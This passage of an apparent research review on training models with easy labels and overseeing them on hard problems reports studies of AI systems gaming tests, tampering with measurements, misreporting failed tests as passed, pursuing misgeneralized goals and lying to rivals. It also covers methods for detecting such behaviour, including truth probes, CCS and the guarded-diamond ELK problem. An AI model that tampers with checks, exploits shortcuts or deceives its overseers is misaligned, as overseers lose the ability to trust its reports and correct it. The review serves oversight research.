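| From the same program as the training set | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| From the other program | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |

The number of steps alone can't explain the drop, because the model had trained on six-step problems and did well on those from the first program. But someone who could check only the short problems would have seen almost no difference between the two sets.

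The model used the number of rules as one cue. More rules allow more statements to be proved, and the answer was "true" for 92.7% of training problems with 80 rules. Balancing the training data to remove most of this cue raised accuracy on the other program's six-step problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. Relying on the number of rules therefore caused some of the errors, but the model was probably using other cues too. Like the fragment matching that Dziri and colleagues found in multiplication, these cues work only when new problems resemble the training data.

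### Game agents that pursue the wrong goal

Shortcuts can affect what a model tries to achieve as well as what it answers. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward only for getting the coin, which was always at the right end of the level in training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

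Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct throughout training, but going right earned as much as getting the coin. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. It probably picked up most of those coins because they were in its path.

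In another test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape, so the designers could hardly have predicted this choice from them.

The new levels in these experiments were different but not clearly harder. The experiments show that correct rewards can be consistent with more than one goal, but not that greater difficulty makes the failure more likely.

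### Shortcuts that appear when the honest solution is out of reach

In the cases so far, the model learns a shortcut on the training problems and keeps using it on new ones. A model can also solve easy problems properly and take a forbidden shortcut only when it can't find an honest solution. Checking its work on easy problems then won't reveal that it takes shortcuts on hard ones.

Most of the evidence comes from coding, where automatic tests usually decide whether a model has succeeded. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. No program that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was a violation. GPT-5 passed the tests in 76% and 54% of tasks in two sets based on large software projects, but in only 2.9% of tasks in one set of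 short programming problems. Researchers can detect these violations without knowing how to solve the original problem, which is an advantage for oversight.

Stricter prompt wording lowered GPT-5's rate much more on short problems than on large projects. On another set of short problems, the rate fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% when the prompt told the model to stop and report faulty tests. On the large projects, stricter wording lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model hand the task to a person lowered the rate further, to 9%, but this option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

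Every task in *ImpossibleBench* is impossible, so the benchmark can't show whether violations increase with difficulty. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. They planted shortcuts that let a model win without playing properly, and most models used them more often as the games became harder. Each combination had only ten runs, so the individual rates are rough. Explicitly banning the shortcuts lowered the rates, but not to zero. In a separate test with ten Wordle games in a row, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again.

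Coding studies from 2026 suggest the same. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks and found that harder tasks tended to draw attempts from more models. It also reports that recent Claude models no longer show the behaviour users had complained about. That may hold only for similar tasks, since Roth and colleagues found that another recent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, exploited planted bugs in 36% of game sessions.

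Researchers disagree about whether more capable models take such shortcuts less often. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between a program's score on visible tests and its real correctness, and reports smaller gaps for more capable models. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Zhong and colleagues generally found more violations among more capable models, although newer Claude models had fewer than an older one. The results may differ because a stronger model can complete more of the *SpecBench* tasks honestly, whereas no model can honestly complete the impossible tasks that Zhong and colleagues used.

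Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for a cause inside the models. They had models write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, then took the average difference in activations between the two kinds of story. In Qwen3.6-27B, this "going badly" signal rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with the tests, but barely changed in runs without tampering. On one impossible task, weakening the signal moderately cut the violation rate from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as contradictory but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Weakening the signal further eliminated the violations, but the model then often reported that failing tests had passed.

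The signal would be hard to use as an alarm. It reached the level typical of violations at some point in 73% of the runs without violations. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, it did not distinguish violations from honest failures.

Training a model on coding tasks with faulty tests can also turn this kind of shortcut into a habit, because the training rewards it directly. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow a set of rules or values, then trained it on coding tasks that it could exploit. The earlier training did not prevent violations on new, impossible tasks.

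### Remedies and what they require

Most remedies for learned shortcuts don't need labels on hard problems, but they often need someone to know what the shortcut is.

| Remedy | Needs hard labels? | Needs knowledge of the shortcut? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied easy problems | No | Usually, to know what to vary | All the easy problems may contain the same cue |
| Cases chosen to separate the rules | No, if some easy problems separate them | Yes | The model may learn a new shortcut |
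| Extra training on examples the model keeps getting wrong | No | No | These may include many wrong labels |
| A larger pretrained model | No | No | The training data may contain too few counterexamples |
| Asking a supervisor for help | Yes, or equivalent advice | No | The model may not ask in time |

A small amount of variety in training can help a lot if it's the right kind. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in the level. Training on many different layouts hadn't helped the original agents, because the coin never moved. More variety also failed in the logic experiment, where a model trained on problems from both programs scored only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered version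 of the second program.

If developers know the shortcut, they can add training examples that contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to almost 100%. To test whether BERT had done more than memorise sentence patterns, they left some types of example out of the added data. BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects rose from 0% to 100% without training on that type. But its accuracy on passive sentences where the right answer was yes fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passive sentences where the answer was no, so BERT had probably learned to answer no to all passive sentences.

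Balancing the data against every shortcut quickly becomes impractical. To remove most of the cue that the number of rules in a problem gives, Zhang and colleagues had to generate ten times as many logic problems as they kept. For one combination of three cues, they would have needed at least 55.6 times as many. If two rules that a model could learn give different answers only on problems that nobody can label, developers can't make labelled examples that distinguish them.

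Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, found counterexamples without knowing the shortcut in advance. They selected training examples that a model never learned, or learned and then forgot, and trained the model again on those. Results on unfamiliar data improved substantially on three language tasks. When some labels are wrong, though, the method could select many mislabeled examples. In the pens example, about 29 of the 49 labels that contradict the shortcut are wrong.

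Another option is to use hard problems without labels. *CoinRun* describes an agent that continued learning on the test levels without reward information and then went back for coins that the standard agent missed. The agent can also ask a supervisor for help, but the supervisor has to know what to do in the new situation. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found that asking for help improved results in CoinRun. However, when the agent decided whether to ask based on its internal state, it asked only after making a mistake. The internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all.

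*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that the advantage of pretrained models such as BERT came from learning more from a few counterexamples to the shortcut. When counterexamples were scarce, these models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Larger pretrained models may still avoid some shortcuts because they already have the knowledge that the intended rule requires.

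These results don't show how often current models would learn such shortcuts, because current models are far larger than BERT. The high SGR that Hase and colleagues found with Llama-2 is mildly reassuring. It suggests that easy examples either didn't teach the model shortcuts that hurt it on harder questions or did so only slightly more than hard examples did. But the test could not have detected a shortcut that fails only on problems without an answer key.

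## Models that learn what people believe instead of what is true

Suppose a careful checker labels 1,000 easy problems and gets every label right. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the checker would believe" both fit all 1,000 labels, and adding more correctly labeled problems would not separate them. In the earlier example about pens, by contrast, the intended rule and the shortcut gave different answers on 20 of 1,000 problems. Here the two rules differ only where the checker is wrong, which mostly happens on hard problems. This makes "give the answer the checker would believe" the shortcut that matters most for oversight.

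Labelling mistakes make a model more likely to learn the belief rule. If the checker is wrong about 30 of the 1,000 problems, the belief rule still fits every label, while the truthful rule fits only 970. In the compression account of Marty and colleagues, the truthful rule then needs about 0.194 extra bits per label to account for the mismatches. Even if the belief rule took 1,000 more bits to describe, an ideal learner would switch from the truthful rule to the belief rule after about 5,100 problems, so collecting more labels from the same checker would make the problem worse.

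### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

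Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake that looks fine on video. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the swap somewhere in its calculations. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

Researchers can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand. For instance, they could let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully about plans that people can't follow, which would be easy-to-hard transfer.

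Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. Christiano and colleagues call them the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. If the plan swaps the diamond for a good fake, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

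### Reasons to expect either rule

The direct translator may be simpler than the human simulator. The predictor already represents what happened, so the translator only has to locate the relevant part and express it in words. The human simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions from what they see. If training tends to produce the simpler rule, it might produce the truthful one.

However, translation gets harder as the predictor's representation of the world becomes less like ours. If the predictor represents the room as a mass of atoms, the translator needs a definition of "diamond" in terms of atoms. The size of the human simulator depends only on human reasoning, so it stays the same no matter how the predictor represents the world. A language model has also been trained extensively to predict what people would say.

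Developers could add a penalty to the training to make a model more likely to learn what is true than what people believe. Christiano and colleagues examine several penalties and find a way each could fail. The last row of the table comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the truth | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Translating a few concepts may take less than simulating a person | Translation may become very complex for a large predictor |
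| Computing time | The predictor has already done most of the translator's work | Simulating a person may be quick on the training questions |
| Relying on results the predictor computes late | The video comes last, and the simulator needs it | The predictor may work out early on that people will be fooled |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator suits one predictor, while a simulator needs only a video | The simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers with any other |
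| Answers that vary too little | Different events can produce the same video, and a person would describe them all in the same way | The simulator can pick at random among the events a person would consider possible |

Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work however capable AI becomes, so they reject a proposal once they can describe any possible case, however unlikely, in which it fails. Their objections therefore don't show that training would produce the human simulator. They say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Experiments can show which rule models learn in particular cases.

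### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list that contains a diamond object, and code for a "robber" and a "protector" then changes the list. Three checks test whether the diamond is still there, for example by printing the list and looking for the word "Diamond". In some programs, the robber removes the diamond but other code makes all three checks pass anyway. Roger and colleagues call this measurement tampering. In these programs, passing the checks stands in for whether a person would believe the diamond is still there.

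The programs form an easy, trusted set, in which the checks are always right, and a harder, untrusted set, in which they are sometimes wrong. A detection method can use the check results from both sets, but not the diamond's true location in the untrusted programs. It has to distinguish real successes from fake ones when all the checks pass in either case.

The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. A score of 1 means the method always ranks the real success higher, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means it always ranks the fake higher. AUROC measures only the ranking, so a method can score well even if nobody knows what cutoff separates real successes from fakes.

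On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, although the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true labels. The other three datasets were harder. One contains stories by GPT-4 in which an AI has to make a profit and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. Probes trained on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5 on the untrusted ones, so what they had learned from the easy stories led them to rank fakes above real successes. (GPT-4 also decided what was true in each story, so these labels are less certain than those for the vault.)

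The best technique for the stories used failed tampering attempts. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise cases in which some checks passed and others failed, then used it to look for signs of tampering in cases where all the checks passed. The technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect, and it needs several checks and some tampering attempts that fail.

In another dataset, the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct. A function meant to add two numbers can pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 by doubling the first number. No technique closed much of the gap here, but the model did poorly even with the true labels, so it may not have had much relevant knowledge to bring out. All the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

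### Good scores for the wrong reason

A model can do well on harder problems and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned reward models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. They tested the models on 69 shifts between training and test tasks, several of them from easy to hard. After training on easy pattern puzzles, a model based on LLaMA-30B reached 75% accuracy on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. A version trained on Python problems reached 84% on questions about American history.

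Clymer and colleagues then wrote tests in which the response that followed the instructions was not the one that sounded more like ordinary human text. When a prompt forbade something but mentioned a $100 reward for doing it, the models often chose the response that disobeyed. They also tended to choose responses that repeated common human misconceptions or reasoning errors.

To look for a cause, the researchers compared the LLaMA-30B model's choices with the simple rule of picking whichever response the pretrained model assigned a higher probability as text. The trained model's choices matched this rule on 70% of the test examples but were correct on only 66%. Larger models did better on the ordinary changes of task but, on average, no better on the tests designed to expose the wrong rule.

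Clymer and colleagues collected 15 of the hardest changes of task into a benchmark called GENIES. The best of the seven training methods they compared scored near or below chance on six of the 15. Even a perfect score on GENIES would not show that a model had learned what is true instead of what people believe because, as they point out, a model could do well on every task by imitating human judgement.

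### Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones

Even if a model's answers follow the wrong rule, a probe might still find the right answer in its activations. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, using eight pretrained models with up to 12 billion parameters and twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 13 = 35.

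The main experiment trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob in the prompt. The probes therefore had to work both on harder questions and when the model was giving wrong answers.

| Probe | Average AUROC on hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on Bob's labels, tested with Bob | 0.53 |
| Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested with Bob (best method) | 0.79 |
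| Trained on correct labels, tested with Alice | 0.87 |

The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between 0.53 and 0.87 on average. This measure resembles the SGR, but its baseline is a probe trained on wrong answers, while the SGR's is an untrained model. Recovery varied widely by task, with 86% on natural language inference but only 40% on science questions.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the wrong answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as the best probe on the kind of questions it was trained on. Overseers could apply the same rule without labels for hard questions.

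These results are encouraging because the models kept information about the right answer while giving the wrong one, and labels on easy problems were enough to recover much of it. Recovery also improved with more capable models.

But the setup is artificial, and in one respect it is much easier than the vault, where the labels on easy cases fit both the truth and what people believe. Bob's rules give wrong answers even on easy questions, so correct labels on Alice's easy questions already rule out "the answer Bob would give". The probe could still have learned "the answer this model is about to give", but the experiment shows that in the middle layers it mostly didn't.

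The models also learned from Alice's correct labels before anyone trained a probe, and those labels were not limited to easy questions. Real developers would have no such labels for hard problems. The fine-tuning was also fairly light, and a single name triggered the errors. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a small added set, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they were able to compare. A model that had imitated human errors throughout its training might keep less of the truth separate from those errors.

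### Probes whose labels fit two meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies probes whose training labels fit two meanings perfectly. In one game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the bit to an ally and its opposite to a rival. The secret bit and the required answer are always the same in rounds with an ally, so a probe trained only on those rounds could be detecting either one.

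Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time. Probes trained on ally rounds then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in rival rounds, so they ranked the rounds almost perfectly backwards. In those rounds the required answer is the opposite of the bit, which means that

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth = 0.994

The probe meant to detect the truth instead detected the required answer almost perfectly. Probes trained on both kinds of round, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still recoverable from them.

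The ally-trained probes did not always get the bit backwards. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, they scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new ally rounds, but one scored 0.080 on rival rounds and the other 0.986. Someone who could check only the ally rounds would have no grounds for choosing between them.

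The probes trained on both kinds of round had about twice as many examples, which may explain some of their advantage. They may also have just detected a copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. More importantly, they were trained on true labels for rounds in which the model lies, and overseers would not have such labels for hard problems.

### Truth probes on new kinds of statement

Probes trained on simple facts can fail even when nobody is lying and the only change is the word "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes from the fourth layer onwards, trained on the simplest statements, were almost perfect on similar statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

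Probes seem to generalize better in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones in all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but worked in all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Negating a statement is only a small change, though, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that a probe trained on one task often fails on another. It suggests that models represent truth differently in different kinds of task.

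Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, is closer to the problem of models learning what people believe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes that were each trained on one of five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every type at once, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. The model therefore has a general truth signal, but finding it took labelled examples of sycophancy.

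There is also some evidence that models represent belief and truth separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people of an earlier era believed with falsehoods nobody believed. The direction in the activations that separates the two groups was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the belief and truth signals are nearly unrelated. This should make it possible to find one without the other. It also means that training that happens to reward "what people believe" can readily use the belief signal.

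### Looking for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one alternative is to use none. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a property that behaves logically like truth. It works in four steps:

- Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
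- Record the model's activations for both versions, and subtract the average of all the "yes" versions or all the "no" versions, so that the words themselves don't give the answer away.
- Use a probe to turn each result into a probability that the version is true.
- Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible.

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

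The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. If p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten sets of questions. The models' own zero-shot answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions in the prompt to mislead one model, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%.

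However, a small loss doesn't rule out that CCS has found what people believe instead of what is true. The answers a typical person would give are also consistent, because someone who says yes to a question doesn't say no to it as well. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the CCS scale means "true".

CCS needs no labels, so it can train directly on the hard questions. But in the tests by Mallen and colleagues, it recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on Alice's easy questions and only 15% when it trained on all the questions.

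### A professor's opinion

Canavan and colleagues tested easy-to-hard probes and label-free methods on data with some of the difficulties of real tasks. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The label-free methods included CCS and a simpler probe that uses the main direction in which the "yes" and "no" versions of an example differ. They also included bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels examples that then serve as solved examples in the next round. The models were base versions of Llama 3.1, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

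One test gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each of a set of school arithmetic problems and asked which was better. In one version, the prompt also said that a professor favoured one of the solutions. The researchers picked at random which solution the professor favoured, so a model that always agreed with the professor would be right half the time.

Mentioning the professor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one of the solutions changed most scores by less than 5 points, and altering the tense of one solution changed most scores by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor does more harm because agreement with a person stands out more in the model's activations. Training a probe on number comparisons can't teach it to ignore professors, because none of the comparisons mentions one.

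In the next test, the methods had to judge political statements from a fact-checking website. The question in each prompt was either whether a statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. For both questions, almost every method gave answers closer to the political labels than to the factual ones. Only ensembles of the simpler label-free probes gave answers closer to the factual labels when the question was about facts.

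A test with online comments gave a similar result. The prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, but the predictions from every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. So the methods mostly picked up whatever was most prominent in the model, even when the prompt clearly specified something else.

### Mostly safe commands

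Label-free methods usually train on equal numbers of true and false examples, but someone looking for rare attacks would have almost only harmless examples. To test this case, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands. Some sequences were safe, and others downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malicious software. The task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones.

When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, every label-free method had an AUROC of 0.75 or less. The number-comparison probe did best, with 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, meaning it ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87% of the time. It never trained on the commands, so their imbalance couldn't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, its AUROC was only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 with balanced data. The smaller model therefore had useful information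 that the number-comparison probe missed.

The 0.87 is striking for a probe trained only on statements about numbers, but a flaw in the data makes it less certain. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method that only recognised the weaker model's style would have an AUROC of about 0.79.

The researchers also varied the balance of correct and incorrect solutions in the arithmetic data, with less predictable results. CCS subtracts the average of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions. If every solution in the training set is correct, all the "yes" versions are true and all the "no" versions are false, so the subtraction should also remove the truth signal. CCS did get much worse with only correct solutions. The same should happen when every solution is incorrect, but in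 that case CCS did as well as it did with balanced data, or better.

### Questions with no factual answer

Some hard questions have no answer that anyone could check, or depend on values. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high truth scores, incorrect ones low scores and political claims scores near the middle. The researchers measured this with

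relative confidence = ½ × variance of the arithmetic scores / variance of all the scores

The value is close to 100% if the political scores all lie near the average arithmetic score, and 50% if the two kinds of score have the same distribution. Every easy-to-hard and label-free method stayed below 60%. If both kinds of score have the same average, a value of 60% means the political scores vary about 80% as widely as the arithmetic ones. Bootstrapped prompting, for example, ranked the arithmetic solutions well, but its scores were just as confident on politics. A user who saw only the scores couldn't tell which ones reflected knowledge.

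The researchers acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic, and some methods mainly learned to tell the two subjects apart. The study also left out fine-tuning, so the results apply only to probes and prompting.

### Combining methods

Label-free methods find prominent features in the hard problems, and labels on easy problems might then show which of those features represents truth. Canavan and colleagues combined the two by training a probe to minimise both the CCS loss on the hard problems and its errors on the easy number comparisons.

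They also built ensembles of up to 256 probes, hoping at least some would track the truth. One version weighted the probes by agreement, reversing any that usually disagreed with the rest. Another gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 counted about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

These methods sometimes did better than the originals, as the ensembles did on political statements, but none was reliable across all the tests. If most of the probes respond to the professor, weighting them by agreement will favor those probes, because they agree with one another. Weighting by performance on number comparisons can't separate probes that track human belief from probes that track truth, because people compare numbers correctly.

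Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use. One partial answer is to check whether the model is behaving unusually, without trying to find the right answer. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that learned from Alice's easy questions what probe outputs normally look like. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Someone would still have to set the threshold for what counts as unusual, and a hard question might look unusual even when the model answers it truthfully.

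### Labels from people who know more

The most direct remedy is to find cases where the checker is wrong but someone else knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person operate the vault and try to fool another, the observer. The operator can correctly label tampering that the observer misses. A reporter that simulated the observer would get some of these training questions wrong, so training would no longer favour it.

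A reporter could still pass by simulating a better-informed person who thinks of every trick a human operator might use. Giving the operator AI assistants would extend the labels to subtler tricks, but the reporter could then simulate what the operator and assistants understand together. This training could make a reporter truthful about many things that would fool an ordinary checker, but it provides no labels for a plan that depends on something no person understands, even with help.

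## Whether judges trained on easy problems can grade hard ones

A sudoku that takes an hour to solve can take only a minute to check. Similarly, a reward model trained on easy problems might be able to grade hard ones that it can't solve, but its grades would have to stay accurate while another model learns to get high grades from it.

### How a judge guides a solver

The solver writes solutions and the judge scores them. A judge can be a reward model or a general language model instructed to check the work. Sun and colleagues used two main kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns from whole solutions, labelled by whether the final answer is right, and gives each new solution one score. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and scores each step. Developers can combine the step scores by taking the lowest or multiplying them. For steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and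 0.5, the lowest is 0.5 and the product is about 0.41.

In best-of-n selection, the solver writes n solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Weighted voting groups the solutions by final answer, adds up the scores in each group and picks the answer with the highest total. Ordinary majority voting picks the most common answer and needs no judge. The three methods can disagree, as in this invented case with six solutions:

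| Final answer | Judge's scores | Number of solutions | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Majority voting picks 7, weighted voting picks 9 and best-of-n picks 4. These methods only choose among solutions, but a developer can also use the scores as rewards in RL, which changes the solver.

### Judges trained on levels 1 to 3

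Sun and colleagues tested this in 2024 on MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained solvers and judges on levels 1 to 3, then tested them on 500 problems from all five levels. The models were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a mathematics model from 2023.

After RL, the 7B model solved 34.0% of the test problems, slightly more than the 33.0% solved by an earlier model trained on all levels. The 34B model reached 52.5% when the judge helped choose among 1,024 solutions per problem, but much of that accuracy came from voting. Without a judge, the 34B model trained on one of the study's two sets of worked solutions solved 24.8% with a single answer and 46.0% by majority vote over 256 answers.

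Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, by a larger margin on harder problems. Sun and colleagues conclude that training on easy problems carries over to hard ones better for judges than for solvers. But the margin may be larger on harder problems partly because majority voting already gets most easy problems right, which leaves the judge little to improve.

### The gains counted in problems

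The results after RL look weaker when split by difficulty. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 238 easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and 262 hard ones (levels 4 and 5). The 7B models first learned from two sets of worked solutions, PRM800K and MetaMath. PPO, an RL method, updates the solver as it writes new answers, while iterative DPO trains it in rounds on pairs of better and worse answers.

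| Solutions | Further training | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None | 67 (28.2%) | 32 (12.2%) |
| PRM800K | PPO, easy questions, answer key only | 100 (42.0%) | 37 (14.1%) |
| PRM800K | PPO, all questions, with judge | 108 (45.4%) | 39 (14.9%) |
| MetaMath | None | 105 (44.1%) | 39 (14.9%) |
| MetaMath | PPO, easy questions, answer key only | 121 (50.8%) | 40 (15.3%) |
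| MetaMath | PPO, all questions, with judge | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO, easy questions, with judge | 128 (53.8%) | 42 (16.0%) |
| MetaMath | Iterative DPO, all questions, with judge | 118 (49.6%) | 28 (10.7%) |

After training on PRM800K, PPO with the judge raised the number of problems solved by 41 on the easy set but only seven on the hard set. After training on MetaMath, the gains were 23 and three. The gains on easy problems are far too large to be chance. On the hard problems, a score near 14% has a standard error of about two points, or six problems. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the model answered the same questions before and after RL. Even so, the gain of seven would be convincing only if, after RL, the model failed at most one of the 32 hard problems it had solved before. The gain of three could be chance even if it still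 solved every hard problem it had solved before.

The judge itself contributed even less. Models trained with PPO on easy questions, with an answer key and no judge, already solved 37 and 40 hard problems. Adding the hard questions and the judge raised each count by two. Switching from PRM800K to MetaMath solutions let the model solve seven more hard problems without any RL.

After iterative DPO on all questions, with a judge providing the only feedback on the hard ones, the model solved 28 hard problems, down from 39. When Sun and colleagues repeated this training with answer keys for the hard questions too, the model solved 32, still fewer than before training. So training on hard questions seems to have hurt this model even when the feedback included correct answers.

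### Competition programming

Sun and colleagues also trained outcome reward models on introductory programming problems and used them to choose among programs for harder ones. On 100 competition problems, the 34B solver's first program was never fully correct, but the program chosen from 16 attempts was fully correct on three. The results were the same for the 7B solver. Three problems out of 100 are too few to rule out chance.

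The evidence is better for the 300 interview problems, which are of medium difficulty. The 34B solver went from 10 correct programs to 32 on these problems, and the 7B solver went from 8 to 15. So the judge carried over to somewhat harder programming problems, at least for the larger model.

A separate test measured how many problems would be solved if a perfect judge chose from 16 programs per problem. With the 34B solver, the trained judge reached about 68% of that number on introductory problems, 58% on interview problems and 38% on competition problems. The competition figure represents only three problems out of eight, and the 7B models showed no such decline.

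### How a solver exposes a judge's mistakes

A judge that is almost always right can still fail when it has to choose among many answers. Suppose one solution in 200 contains a mistake that the judge scores above every correct solution. Testing the judge on single solutions would barely reveal the problem. But the chance of at least one such solution is 8% among 16 solutions and 99% among 1,024, so best-of-n with 1,024 solutions would almost always pick a wrong answer. RL has a similar effect because rewarding the mistake makes it more common. Researchers use the term over-optimisation when the judge's scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

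Weighted voting is less vulnerable, because a single high-scoring mistake can't outweigh many moderately good solutions that agree. Sun and colleagues found that it worked better than best-of-n, and suggest that best-of-n may suffer from over-optimisation.

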